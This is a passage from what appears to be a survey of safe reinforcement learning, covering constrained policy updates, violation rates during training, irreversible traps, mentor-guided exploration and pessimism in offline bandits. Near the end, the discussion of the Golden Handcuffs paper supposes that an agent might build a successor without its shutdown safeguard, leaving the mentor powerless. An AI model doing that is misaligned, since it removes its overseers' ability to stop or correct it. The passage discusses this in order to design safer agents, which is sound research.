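This term falls without limit as the policy approaches the threshold. Its slope is inversely proportional to the margin, so shrinking the margin from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the push away from the threshold ten times stronger. The method also limits the size of each update so that the policy can't jump over the threshold.

The method has to start from a known policy that meets every threshold with some margin, such as a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. It also needs a huge number of human judgments. For a policy with d adjustable parameters and a permitted error ε, the bound on that number is of order ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷. This is about a trillion for ten parameters and an error of 0.1, and language models have billions of parameters. In experiments on a small artificial problem and a language model, the method stayed within its limits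 throughout training. A Lagrangian method repeatedly broke them but came closer to the best possible reward.

### Violations in deep reinforcement learning

Tabular methods can't handle camera images or a robot's continuous movements, so practical systems use neural networks. Researchers often test these on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards or run under a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports results for single robots on 40 navigation and six speed-limit tasks. A robot incurs a cost when it touches or moves a hazard, leaves a safe region or goes too fast (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). In *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for these experiments, each algorithm trains for ten million steps with a cost limit of 25 per episode. A four-legged robot trained without a constraint had an average cost of 933, so meeting the limit requires very different behaviour.

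The cost at the end of training is a poor guide to the cost earlier on, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often the cost exceeded the limit during training. They combined three methods for setting the penalty on cost with standard learning algorithms, including PPO and TRPO, which both restrict how much the policy can change in one update. The third method, ADRC, is designed to anticipate changes in cost and correct the penalty before violations build up.

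| Algorithm and task | Simple price update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box with a car | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, driving a race car to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, pushing a box with a car | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, driving a race car to a goal | 64% | 49% | 34% |

Better control of the penalty clearly helps, but even the best combination in the table was over the limit for more than a quarter of training. Some of this is deliberate, because ADRC starts with a looser limit and tightens it gradually. Some is hard to avoid for a learner that starts with no knowledge of the hazards. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) calls an initial burst of violations inevitable for its method, which doesn't learn a model of the environment. A tighter limit at the start made the burst smaller but didn't remove it.

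Learning from fewer trials can also reduce violations. Off-policy methods reuse data from earlier policies, but they tend to underestimate cost, because training favours actions whose estimated costs are too low. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which explores by shifting the policy's action towards one that might earn more. COX-Q shortens the shift if it would take the estimated cost over the limit. If the estimated cost is already too high, COX-Q allows only shifts that should neither raise the cost nor lower the reward.

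Li, Kooij and Spaan tested COX-Q in a driving simulator with a cost limit close to zero. At an intersection without traffic lights, the car crashed or left the road 1,123 times during 512,000 training steps, not counting the first 5,120. PPO with PID control did so 4,969 times, and CAL, an earlier off-policy method, 739 times. In 2,000 test drives after training, COX-Q had 12 collisions, PPO 183 and CAL 23. COX-Q was thus the safest after training but not during it, although they trained each method only once. All of these counts would be unacceptable on a real road. They acknowledge that COX-Q can't control cost reliably while its cost estimates are poor, especially early in training.

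### Starting from a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which avoids much of the early danger by starting with a cautious policy learned from a simulator or old data. SOOPER checks the cost at every step, whereas DOPE chooses its policy before an episode begins. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the learner takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the learner may take the action when the estimate is 5, but switches to the cautious policy when it is 7.

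Between episodes, SOOPER trains the learner on simulated runs in a learned model of the environment. A run ends whenever the learner would have to switch to the cautious policy, and its final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn. This rewards the learner for better behaviour that doesn't trigger the switch. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, since data from these can show that more actions are safe.

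In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the starting policy, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout. Three rival methods started from the same policy, but each exceeded the limit in at least one task. A safe starting policy is therefore not enough without a check during learning. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Averaged over five runs, the reward roughly doubled and the cost stayed within the limit.

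### What neural networks cannot guarantee

Those results are encouraging, but they lack DOPE's guarantee. When the states and actions fit in a table, the learner can count how often it has tried each action in each state and turn that count into a confidence interval with a known chance of error. A neural network estimates the cost of an unfamiliar state from other states that seem similar, and there is no general bound on its error. SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Li, Kooij and Spaan warn that, for a similar reason, their own uncertainty estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar actions.

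With neural networks, the learner is also no longer guaranteed to find the best policy it can certify. Linear programming finds that policy exactly when the states and actions fit in a table, but training a network only approximates it, and the result may collect less reward or exceed the safety limit. DOPE's proofs of zero violation and low regret therefore don't apply to neural networks, and Bura and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

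Wendl and colleagues prove safety and a regret bound for continuous states, but their proof does not cover the neural networks they tested. It requires a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, the same kind of quantity that Fiedler and colleagues could not derive for a real machine. It also assumes that learning proceeds in episodes with resets, and that from every state the cautious policy costs no more than the best safe policy. A policy from a simulator may meet that last condition in familiar situations but fail it in the unfamiliar ones that exploration leads to.

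## When a mistake cannot be undone

The safety proof for SOOPER relies on resets between episodes, and most other guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on either resets or ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if the learner can eventually get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. After a mistake there, the learner loses only the reward it misses on the way back. CUCRL2, the conservative learner in the simulated shop, needs ergodicity, while UCB-VI and DOPE restart after every episode.

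Many real environments contain traps, which are sets of states that the learner can enter but not leave. A crashed helicopter can't fly back to where it was. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with low regret in a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This problem doesn't show up in analyses that compare the learner at each step only with the best policy from its current state. Once the learner is in a trap, no policy can do better, so it makes no further mistakes by that measure.

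Averages can also hide an irreversible loss. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per time step. A ten-step route leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. This route earns about 89 points per trip on average, while a 20-step route around the crowd earns 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the longer route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

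### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the problem to two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where every later reward is high, and the other to Hell, where every later reward is low. The learner can't leave either place and has no information about which action is which. Suppose each reward is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. For any strategy the learner uses, the actions can be arranged so that it ends up in Hell with probability at least one half. Its expected regret is then at least about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and twice that over 20,000.

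Neither optimism nor pessimism helps the learner choose, because both actions have an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0. The UCB and LCB rules each end in a tie, so the learner has to guess. In a bandit, a learner following the UCB rule would correct a wrong guess by trying the other arm later, but here it gets only one try.

Suppose the learner can also stay where it is for a reward of 0.1 per round. Under the LCB rule, it now stays, because 0.1 is the highest lower bound, and it gives up 0.9 per round forever if Heaven was available. Under the UCB rule, it still tries one of the other two actions, with no better than even odds of reaching Heaven. Waiting doesn't improve those odds, because staying reveals nothing about the other two actions. Any guarantee therefore needs either a more modest goal or information that the learner can't get by trying actions.

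### Keeping a way back

A novice helicopter pilot at first stays low enough to land safely if the power is cut. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) turn this precaution into a constraint. The learner starts from a home state and has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It may follow an exploration policy only if, under this belief, some return policy would bring it home with at least a user-chosen probability p if it were recalled at a random time.

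A single return policy has to work for all the MDPs the learner considers possible. Suppose either the left path or the right path leads home, with equal probability, and the other ends in a pit. A way home exists in both cases, but a learner following a single policy would find it only half the time.

Merging the possible worlds into one average world doesn't work either. Suppose a door on the way home either always opens or never does, again with equal probability. In the average world, each push opens it with probability 0.5, so ten pushes would almost always open it. In reality, ten pushes open it only half the time, because if the first push fails, the other nine will too.

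Moldovan and Abbeel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a policy that meets the constraint. They built an MDP in which paths open or close depending on the values of true-or-false variables, so that a safe policy exists only if some choice of values makes a given logical formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for the safety problem would therefore also determine whether any such formula can be made true, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that does this.

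Their own method solves a stricter problem. It uses the average world but subtracts a penalty for every step with an uncertain result, so the calculated chance of getting home is never higher than the true one. The learner does two calculations after every move.

1. For every state, find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of reaching home.
2. Among the exploration policies whose penalised chance of a safe return is at least p, find the one with the most reward and exploration bonus.

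The second calculation is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve. Every policy it accepts is safe, but it also rejects some safe policies. In one test, the height of an unseen square had five equally likely values, one of which would block the way back. The true chance of return was 0.8, but the penalised calculation gave 0.6.

For a larger test, they simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Mars, using elevation data from orbit. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only five, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. They measured how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps by how far the entropy of its height map fell. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and the entropy fell by 3,214. With the constraint, the entropy fell by 7,680 at p = 0.98, 12,660 at p = 0.90 and 35,975 at p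 = 0.70.

Safety and learning don't always conflict, because a stranded rover learns nothing more. However, setting p = 1 made safe exploration impossible, and setting p = 0.70 leaves a high risk of stranding. The limit also applies to each new plan separately, so the risk can add up over a long mission.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, avoid solving a large linear program at every step. They assume that the result of each action is known exactly and that only the safety of states is uncertain. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, certifies states much as SafeOpt does and picks measurements that could enlarge the certified region. But SafeOpt can jump to any setting, while a rover has to drive there and back. SafeMDP therefore lets the rover enter a certified state only if it can reach that state in one move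 from the region already open to it, and can return to that region through other certified states. The rover then takes the shortest safe path to each measurement.

This rule excludes a flat ledge below a steep drop if the rover couldn't climb back up, even though the ledge itself may be safe. With high probability, the learner never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Like SafeOpt, the method needs a known safe start and a correct assumption about smoothness.

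Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a piece of Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. It explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. When they removed the return requirement, the rover quickly got stuck. When they removed the safety threshold instead, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. They chose narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires and tuned the model to the terrain, so the experiment supports the need for both requirements but doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

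Requiring a way back doesn't solve Heaven or Hell, because neither action has one and the learner would refuse both. The same rule would stop a surgeon from operating, since nobody can undo an incision. The learner must also be able to predict, before it acts, whether it can return. The rover can do this because it sees the heights of the surrounding terrain, but a learner that discovers an action's effects only by taking it can't.

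### Asking a mentor

A learner facing Heaven or Hell could ask a mentor who knows the answer, and one question would be enough. A learner that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor but never becomes independent. The aim is for the learner to perform well while the share of steps at which it asks falls towards zero.

Kosoy proved that this is possible when there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses about the world. The learner can delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in each state, but may otherwise perform badly. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour.

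The algorithm resembles Thompson sampling. At regular intervals, the learner draws a hypothesis from its current belief and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. It also discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the learner delegates to the advisor.

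If future rewards matter for roughly 10,000 steps, Kosoy's bounds allow a regret of 1,000 and about ten delegations, ignoring constants. The learner can also end up performing much better than its advisor, because it picks out the best of the actions the advisor takes. But the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, the bound is 1,000 times larger, and it is useful only if future rewards matter for more than a trillion steps.

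In practice, a learner rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore allow infinitely many states. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The learner never observes these probabilities and can only ask the mentor what to do in the current state.

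The mentor's answer in one state is useful in others because of an assumption called local generalisation. If the learner copies what the mentor did in a state at distance D from its current one, its risk of catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L·D, where L is a constant. Similarly, a doctor can treat a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray like a 3-millimetre one.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks its mentor a question falls to zero, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action carries only a tiny risk each time, but the learner takes it so often that catastrophe becomes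 almost certain.

Suppose L = 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The learner has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk of catastrophe per wrong guess is one in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds is less than one in 50,000.

The proof relies on a mentor whose behaviour follows no overall pattern. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the total extra risk and the share of rounds with a question fall to zero as the number of rounds grows. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every combination of two actions. It is 1 for rules of the form "treat if the reading is above some threshold". A class with a finite VC dimension is learnable if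 the states aren't too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary picks the states freely, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

A learner can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, so safety alone doesn't mean it does well. The 2025 paper therefore extends the result to total reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. It builds the algorithm and its guarantee in stages.

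1. Start with a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and then sees the right answer in every round. If the mentor's policy is in a learnable class, the number of mistakes over T rounds grows at most logarithmically.
2. Show the algorithm the answer in only about k randomly chosen rounds. The bound on mistakes rises by a factor of about T/k.
3. Before following a prediction, check whether the mentor has already chosen that action in a state within a distance ε. If not, ask. A mistake can now add at most L·ε to the risk of catastrophe, so the total extra risk is at most L·ε times the number of mistakes.
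4. Convert risk into reward. If the total extra risk is at most R for every possible definition of catastrophe, the learner visits nearly the same states as the mentor would. Visiting worse states costs at most T·R in reward, and taking worse actions in them costs at most another R.

The last stage changes only the analysis, not the algorithm. With suitable choices of k and ε, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

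T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithmic and other factors, where n is how many numbers describe a state. Regret here means the reward lost compared with the mentor, with both starting from the same state. A learner that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore gets no credit for making the best of Hell.

Both quantities grow more slowly than T, but only slightly so when n is large. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if one number describes the state, and about 530,000 if ten do. To ask in only 1% of steps, the learner would need 10⁸ steps in the first case and 10⁴⁴ in the second. More dimensions require more questions because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space. It takes ten billion points to cover a ten-dimensional cube as densely as ten evenly spaced points cover a line. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a dataset collected in advance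 could replace much of this questioning.

The method also needs a perfect way of telling whether a state is unfamiliar, which remains an open problem for images and other complex inputs. If the learner mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it doesn't ask the mentor. Because it learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores rewards, it is guaranteed only to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's learner can approach the best possible policy.

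### Giving up full optimality

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a learner in a dangerous world should not aim for the best possible policy. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, it eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. This is a weak requirement, since an agent in a trap meets it easily. Yet they proved that such an agent, if it never finds a way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An incapacitated agent no longer has any opportunity to destroy itself, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing most of its abilities.

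The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff edge onto a ledge five times, with poor results. Its experience can't rule out a world in which a sixth jump would bring maximum reward for ever, so an agent that has to be optimal in every possible world must eventually jump again. The same argument applies to the seventh jump, and to any other behaviour. If some behaviour carries at least a 1% chance of destruction each time, an agent that never stops returning to it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

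One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

The theorem puts no bound on when the outcome it predicts will occur, and it covers only agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. SafeMDP rules out most of these worlds by assuming smoothness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as long as that assumption is true. The result is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen to a particular robot, but it is a strong argument against making optimality in every environment the goal of safe exploration.

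An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs may sensibly stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second has a 0.5 probability of earning 0 for ever; otherwise, it earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. But if it still earns nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever earn anything falls to about 1%, and the agent expects to lose more reward than it gains by testing it again. By stopping, the agent might miss the reward of 1, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

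Their alternative, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the chance that Mentee defers to the mentor falls to zero, while its long-run performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's. The mentor needn't be skilled or able to explain what is dangerous, as long as its own actions are safe. Acting safely is easier than vetoing bad actions, because a person may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence simply by never thinking of it, but fail to recognise it when a machine begins it.

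An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The safety guarantee covers only exploration, however, so Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs and those beliefs are wrong.

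*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) addresses part of this gap. Its agent also explores under a mentor's guidance, and it hands control to the mentor as soon as an event fits a simple description of a catastrophe. The mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down. This helps only if the description covers early signs of trouble, because the handover comes after the event has begun. The mentor may also be powerless if the agent has already created a successor without the same safeguard. The exact agent isn't computable, so any real system could only approximate it.

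## Choosing an action from a fixed dataset

All the methods so far let the learner act. The simplest problem for a learner that may not explore at all is a bandit with no rounds left. The learner receives a record of somebody else's choices and picks one arm, which it can never change. Simple regret measures its loss.

Suppose a clinic's records cover two treatments that either work (a reward of 1) or fail (a reward of 0). Treatment A worked for 600 of 1,000 patients, an average of 0.60. Treatment B worked for both of the patients who received it, an average of 1.0. With K arms and n pulls of an arm, a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives that arm a confidence radius of

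r = √(ln(K/δ) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K lower bounds hold at once. For K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.043 for A and 0.96 for B. The table shows how three rules score the treatments and what each rule loses if A's true mean is 0.60.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Loss if B's mean is 0.3 | Loss if B's mean is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (average) | 0.60 | 1.00 | B | 0.3 | 0 |
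| UCB (upper bound) | 0.64 | 1.96 | B | 0.3 | 0 |
| LCB (lower bound) | 0.56 | 0.04 | A | 0 | 0.3 |

In a live bandit, UCB's choice of B would be sensible, because a few more patients would show whether B is as good as its score suggests, and the learner could still go back to A. With a fixed dataset, the learner doesn't benefit from that information. But the losses in the table are symmetrical, so the example alone doesn't favour pessimism. The argument for LCB depends on which datasets are likely and what guarantee is needed.

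### Lucky averages

An arm with few pulls can have a high average by luck, and the more such arms there are, the more likely one of them is to have the highest average. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best arm always pays 0.5 and every other arm pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. If the dataset contains one pull each of ten inferior arms, at least one of them will have paid 1 with probability 94%, and the greedy rule then picks an inferior arm. Its expected loss is about 0.24, even if the dataset also contains a million pulls of the best arm.

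LCB avoids this mistake. With 11 arms and δ = 0.05, the radius after one pull is 1.64, so no arm with a single pull can have a lower bound above zero. The best arm's lower bound is above zero after only 11 pulls.

Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the problem can arise at any dataset size of 500 pulls or more. For any loss below 0.3, there is a bandit on which the greedy rule's expected loss is at least that large, even though the logging policy chooses the best arm about 91% of the time or more. Chen and colleagues give a simpler example with two arms, which have mean rewards of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains one pull of the worse arm, and the rest are of the better arm. The greedy rule's expected loss is at least 0.075 however large the dataset is, and it approaches 0.16 as the dataset grows. The extra pulls don't help because they are all of the arm whose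 mean is already well estimated.

### The coverage coefficient

The guarantee for LCB has a short proof. While the confidence bounds hold, the best arm's true mean is at most twice its radius above its lower bound. The chosen arm has a lower bound at least as high, and its true mean is no lower than that. The loss is therefore at most

2r(a*),

where a* is the best arm. If A is the better treatment, LCB loses at most 0.086. If B is better, the formula gives 1.92, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

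UCB's loss is at most twice the confidence radius of the arm it chooses, as in a live bandit. But with a fixed dataset that radius never shrinks, and UCB tends to choose the arm with the largest radius.

LCB's loss thus depends on how often the dataset contains the best arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C* = 1 / p(a*),

where p(a*) is the probability that the logging policy chooses the best arm. If the logging policy always chooses the best arm, C* is 1. If it does so one time in 20, C* is 20, and if it never does, C* is infinite. In an MDP, C* is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the best policy would visit a state and take an action there and how often that pair occurs in the data.

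A dataset of N pulls contains about N/C* pulls of the best arm. Putting this number into the formula for the radius gives LCB a loss of at most order

√(C*/N),

up to a logarithmic factor. With ten arms, 10,000 pulls and δ = 0.05, the detailed version of the theorem limits the loss to 0.07 if C* is 2 and to 0.35 if C* is 50, in each case with probability at least 90%. The learner doesn't need to know C*, which is just as well, because calculating it would require knowing which arm is best. Rashidinejad and colleagues also proved that when C* may be as large as some given value of 2 or more, no rule has a better worst-case rate than this, apart from the logarithmic factor.

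A linear model requires weaker coverage because data on some actions also provide evidence about others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) defines coverage for such models using combinations of features instead of individual actions. This measure can be finite when the simple ratio is infinite.

### When copying the record works better

If C* is below 2, the logging policy chooses the best arm more than half the time. The learner can then ignore the rewards and pick the arm that appears most often, which is a simple form of imitation learning. Its chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially as the dataset grows. Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the logging policy picks the better one 60% of the time. With 1,000 pulls, this method would choose the wrong arm less than once in 700 million times, while LCB with δ = 0.05 would do so about once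 in 4,500 times.

Copying the most-played arm fails if the logging policy prefers a worse arm. If the policy in the example picked the better arm only 40% of the time, the most-played arm would almost certainly be the worse one, and more data would make this mistake more likely. The learner can see which arm was played most often, but not whether the people who chose it had good reasons.

LCB becomes greedy when its penalty is tiny and picks the most-played arm when its penalty is enormous. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no penalty setting achieves the best rate both when C* is below 2 and when it is larger. LCB can match the exponential rate when C* is below 2 only if its penalty grows so fast with the size of the dataset that LCB loses its √(C*/N) rate when C* is larger.

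This drawback disappears when the learner must choose an action in each of several contexts, such as one drug for each type of patient. With S contexts, where S is at least 2, LCB's loss is at most of order

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

up to logarithmic factors, and no rule has a better worst-case rate for any value of C*. With ten contexts and 10,000 records, ignoring constants, this is 0.001 if C* is 1 and 0.033 if C* is 2. An exponential rate is impossible here even for a rule that copies experts, because some types of patient may be so rare that the records contain no example of how to treat them.

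### Three rules with the same worst case

The results based on C* concern problems in which the dataset covers the best arm to a stated extent. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped this restriction. They fixed the number of pulls of each arm and allowed any arm to be the best. Their analysis covers every rule that scores an arm by

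average + α/√n.

A positive α makes the rule optimistic, a negative α makes it pessimistic, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. For any α no larger in magnitude than the one used in a standard confidence bound, the worst-case loss is provably at most of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of times the least-pulled arm was pulled. No rule can improve on this worst-case bound by more than that factor.

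All three rules do equally badly in the worst case because the worst case depends on the arm with the least data. The learner has pulled B only twice, so it can't tell whether B is excellent or poor, and its thousand pulls of A don't help. Whichever arm it chooses, B could have a true mean that makes the choice a bad one.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that this is compatible with the case for LCB because the two analyses consider different sets of problems. Fixing C* at a low value excludes the problems where LCB fails, which are those in which the logging policy rarely chose the best arm. LCB's optimality therefore depends partly on assuming that whoever produced the data often chose well.

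Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule for a fixed dataset can be nearly the best on every individual problem, as Lai and Robbins's bound makes possible in a live bandit. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems, which differ only in which arm is better. For example, each arm might have 100 pulls and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 1 for the better arm and 0 for the other. A rule that chooses the first arm unless the second's average reward is more than 0.1 higher makes about 200 times fewer mistakes than greedy if the first arm is better, but over 100 times more if the second is. No single rule can match, in both problems, a rule biased toward the better arm, and the ratio grows without limit as the number of pulls increases.

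That theorem has less practical importance than it might seem. In this example, greedy chooses wrongly less than once in a trillion times, so it hardly matters that it is 200 times worse than another rule. The choice between treatments A and B illustrates the difficulty better, because there the wrong rule loses 0.3.

### Which datasets favour pessimism

Even if no rule is always best, one may be best more often than the others. Xiao and colleagues imagine k arms, of which a random set of m have a huge number of pulls and the rest have one each. LCB can then find the best of the well-sampled arms. UCB does well only if, for some good arm, every worse arm is well sampled, because otherwise it may choose a bad arm with only one pull.

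The upper bound on LCB's loss is lower than the bound for the other rule unless the m well-sampled arms are exactly the m worst. With two arms and m = 1, this exception covers one of the two possible sets of well-sampled arms. With ten arms and m = 5, it covers only one of 252.

In the ten-arm case, the best of five randomly chosen arms has an average rank of 1.8. UCB picks one of the five barely sampled arms, and if chance determines which of them looks best, the arm it picks has an average rank of 5.5.

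Comparing upper bounds doesn't settle which rule loses less, so Xiao and colleagues ran simulations. In one set, they used 100 arms with means spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ran each rule on 500 generated datasets per problem.

- When the best arm supplied 30% of the data and the other 99 shared the rest equally, LCB did better than UCB and greedy. It also won when the tenth-best arm supplied the 30%.
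- When the best arm, or the group of ten best arms, had hardly any pulls and the others shared the data equally, UCB won.

In a further test, they varied the number of arms and chose at random which half or quarter of them to sample well. With two arms, LCB and UCB were each the best rule on half the problems. As the number of arms grew, LCB's share quickly approached 100%.

These results support LCB when the well-sampled arms are at least as good as a random selection. A company's records may not meet this condition. If the company has spent years testing old designs and has just developed several better ones, the well-sampled arms are the worst, and LCB will reject every new design.

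Xiao and colleagues also proposed a criterion that makes the preference for pessimism explicit. It divides a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's mean when we already know which arm is best. This difficulty is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of times the best arm was pulled.

In the clinic, if B's mean is 0.9, LCB loses 0.3 and the difficulty is about 0.71, so the weighted loss is 0.4. If B's mean is 0.3, greedy and UCB lose 0.3 on a problem whose difficulty is about 0.03, so their weighted loss is 9.5. The criterion weights a mistake more heavily when the data contain more information about the best arm.

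LCB's weighted loss never exceeds a constant times √(ln N), while the weighted losses of greedy and UCB can grow without limit. Suppose one of two arms has a mean reward 0.1 higher than the other, and the worse arm has been pulled only once. UCB's expected loss stays at 0.05 or more, while the difficulty shrinks with every pull of the better arm. After a million pulls of that arm, UCB's weighted loss is at least 50. Xiao and colleagues fairly describe this result as a characterisation of pessimism, because it identifies the goal that LCB serves but gives no independent reason to adopt it.

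### The Bayesian objection

A learner may know something about an arm's likely value before testing it. Suppose the clinic knows that B's mean is either 0.3 or 0.9. The chance of two successes in two trials is 0.09 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, so the evidence favours the second by nine to one. Choosing the wrong arm loses 0.3 in either case. A Bayesian learner therefore picks B if it gave the value 0.9 a probability above 10% before seeing the data, whereas LCB picks A whatever that probability was.

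Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that LCB is unsuitable for a learner that wants to minimise regret under such beliefs. An uncertain arm may be much better than expected as well as much worse, and a learner that avoids it gives up the possible gain. Suppose one arm's mean is exactly 0.5 and the learner's belief about the other's is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An LCB rule that subtracts three standard deviations scores the second arm at 0.49 and rejects it, even though that arm has a 99.8% probability of being better and is better by 0.29 on average.

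Their own example has one known arm and many uncertain ones, each with a higher expected reward but a penalty just large enough to make LCB choose the known arm. They prove that LCB's regret can exceed greedy's by an arbitrarily large amount if the penalty is large enough. However, they increase the difference by scaling up the uncertainty, which also increases the range of possible rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no rule's regret can exceed 1.

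The size of the penalty also matters. FlatOPO, the LCB algorithm they tested, subtracts 7.6 standard deviations from each action's estimated reward when δ is 0.1 and the model has five features, and 24 when it has 50. In their simulations, the greedy algorithm did much better than FlatOPO, and they found no penalty size with which FlatOPO beat it. Their own algorithm, BRMOB, had the lowest regret overall, though problems with many more arms than features were harder for it. But they scored all the algorithms using the learner's own beliefs, so the simulations don't test what happens when those beliefs are wrong.

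BRMOB's main advantage comes from choosing randomly between arms to limit its regret. Take the confidence bounds from the clinic, with B's upper bound lowered to 1 because no success rate can be higher. Always picking A could lead to a regret of up to 0.44, and always picking B could lead to a regret of up to 0.60. Picking A with probability 0.58 reduces the largest possible expected regret to 0.26, but it also lowers the guaranteed reward from 0.56 to 0.34. Petrik and colleagues accept that LCB is the right approach if the goal is to maximize the reward guaranteed at a given confidence level. Their disagreement with LCB's supporters is therefore partly about what the learner's goal should be.

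Mixing arms can also help a pessimistic learner when every arm has very few pulls. If 100 arms have one pull each, LCB gives them all the same penalty, so it picks the same arm as greedy. A policy that picks among all 100 arms with equal probability is much easier to evaluate, because its average reward has the same confidence radius as a single arm with 100 pulls. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) presents TRUST, an algorithm that searches over policies that mix arms in this way, and reports that it does better than LCB when data are scarce.

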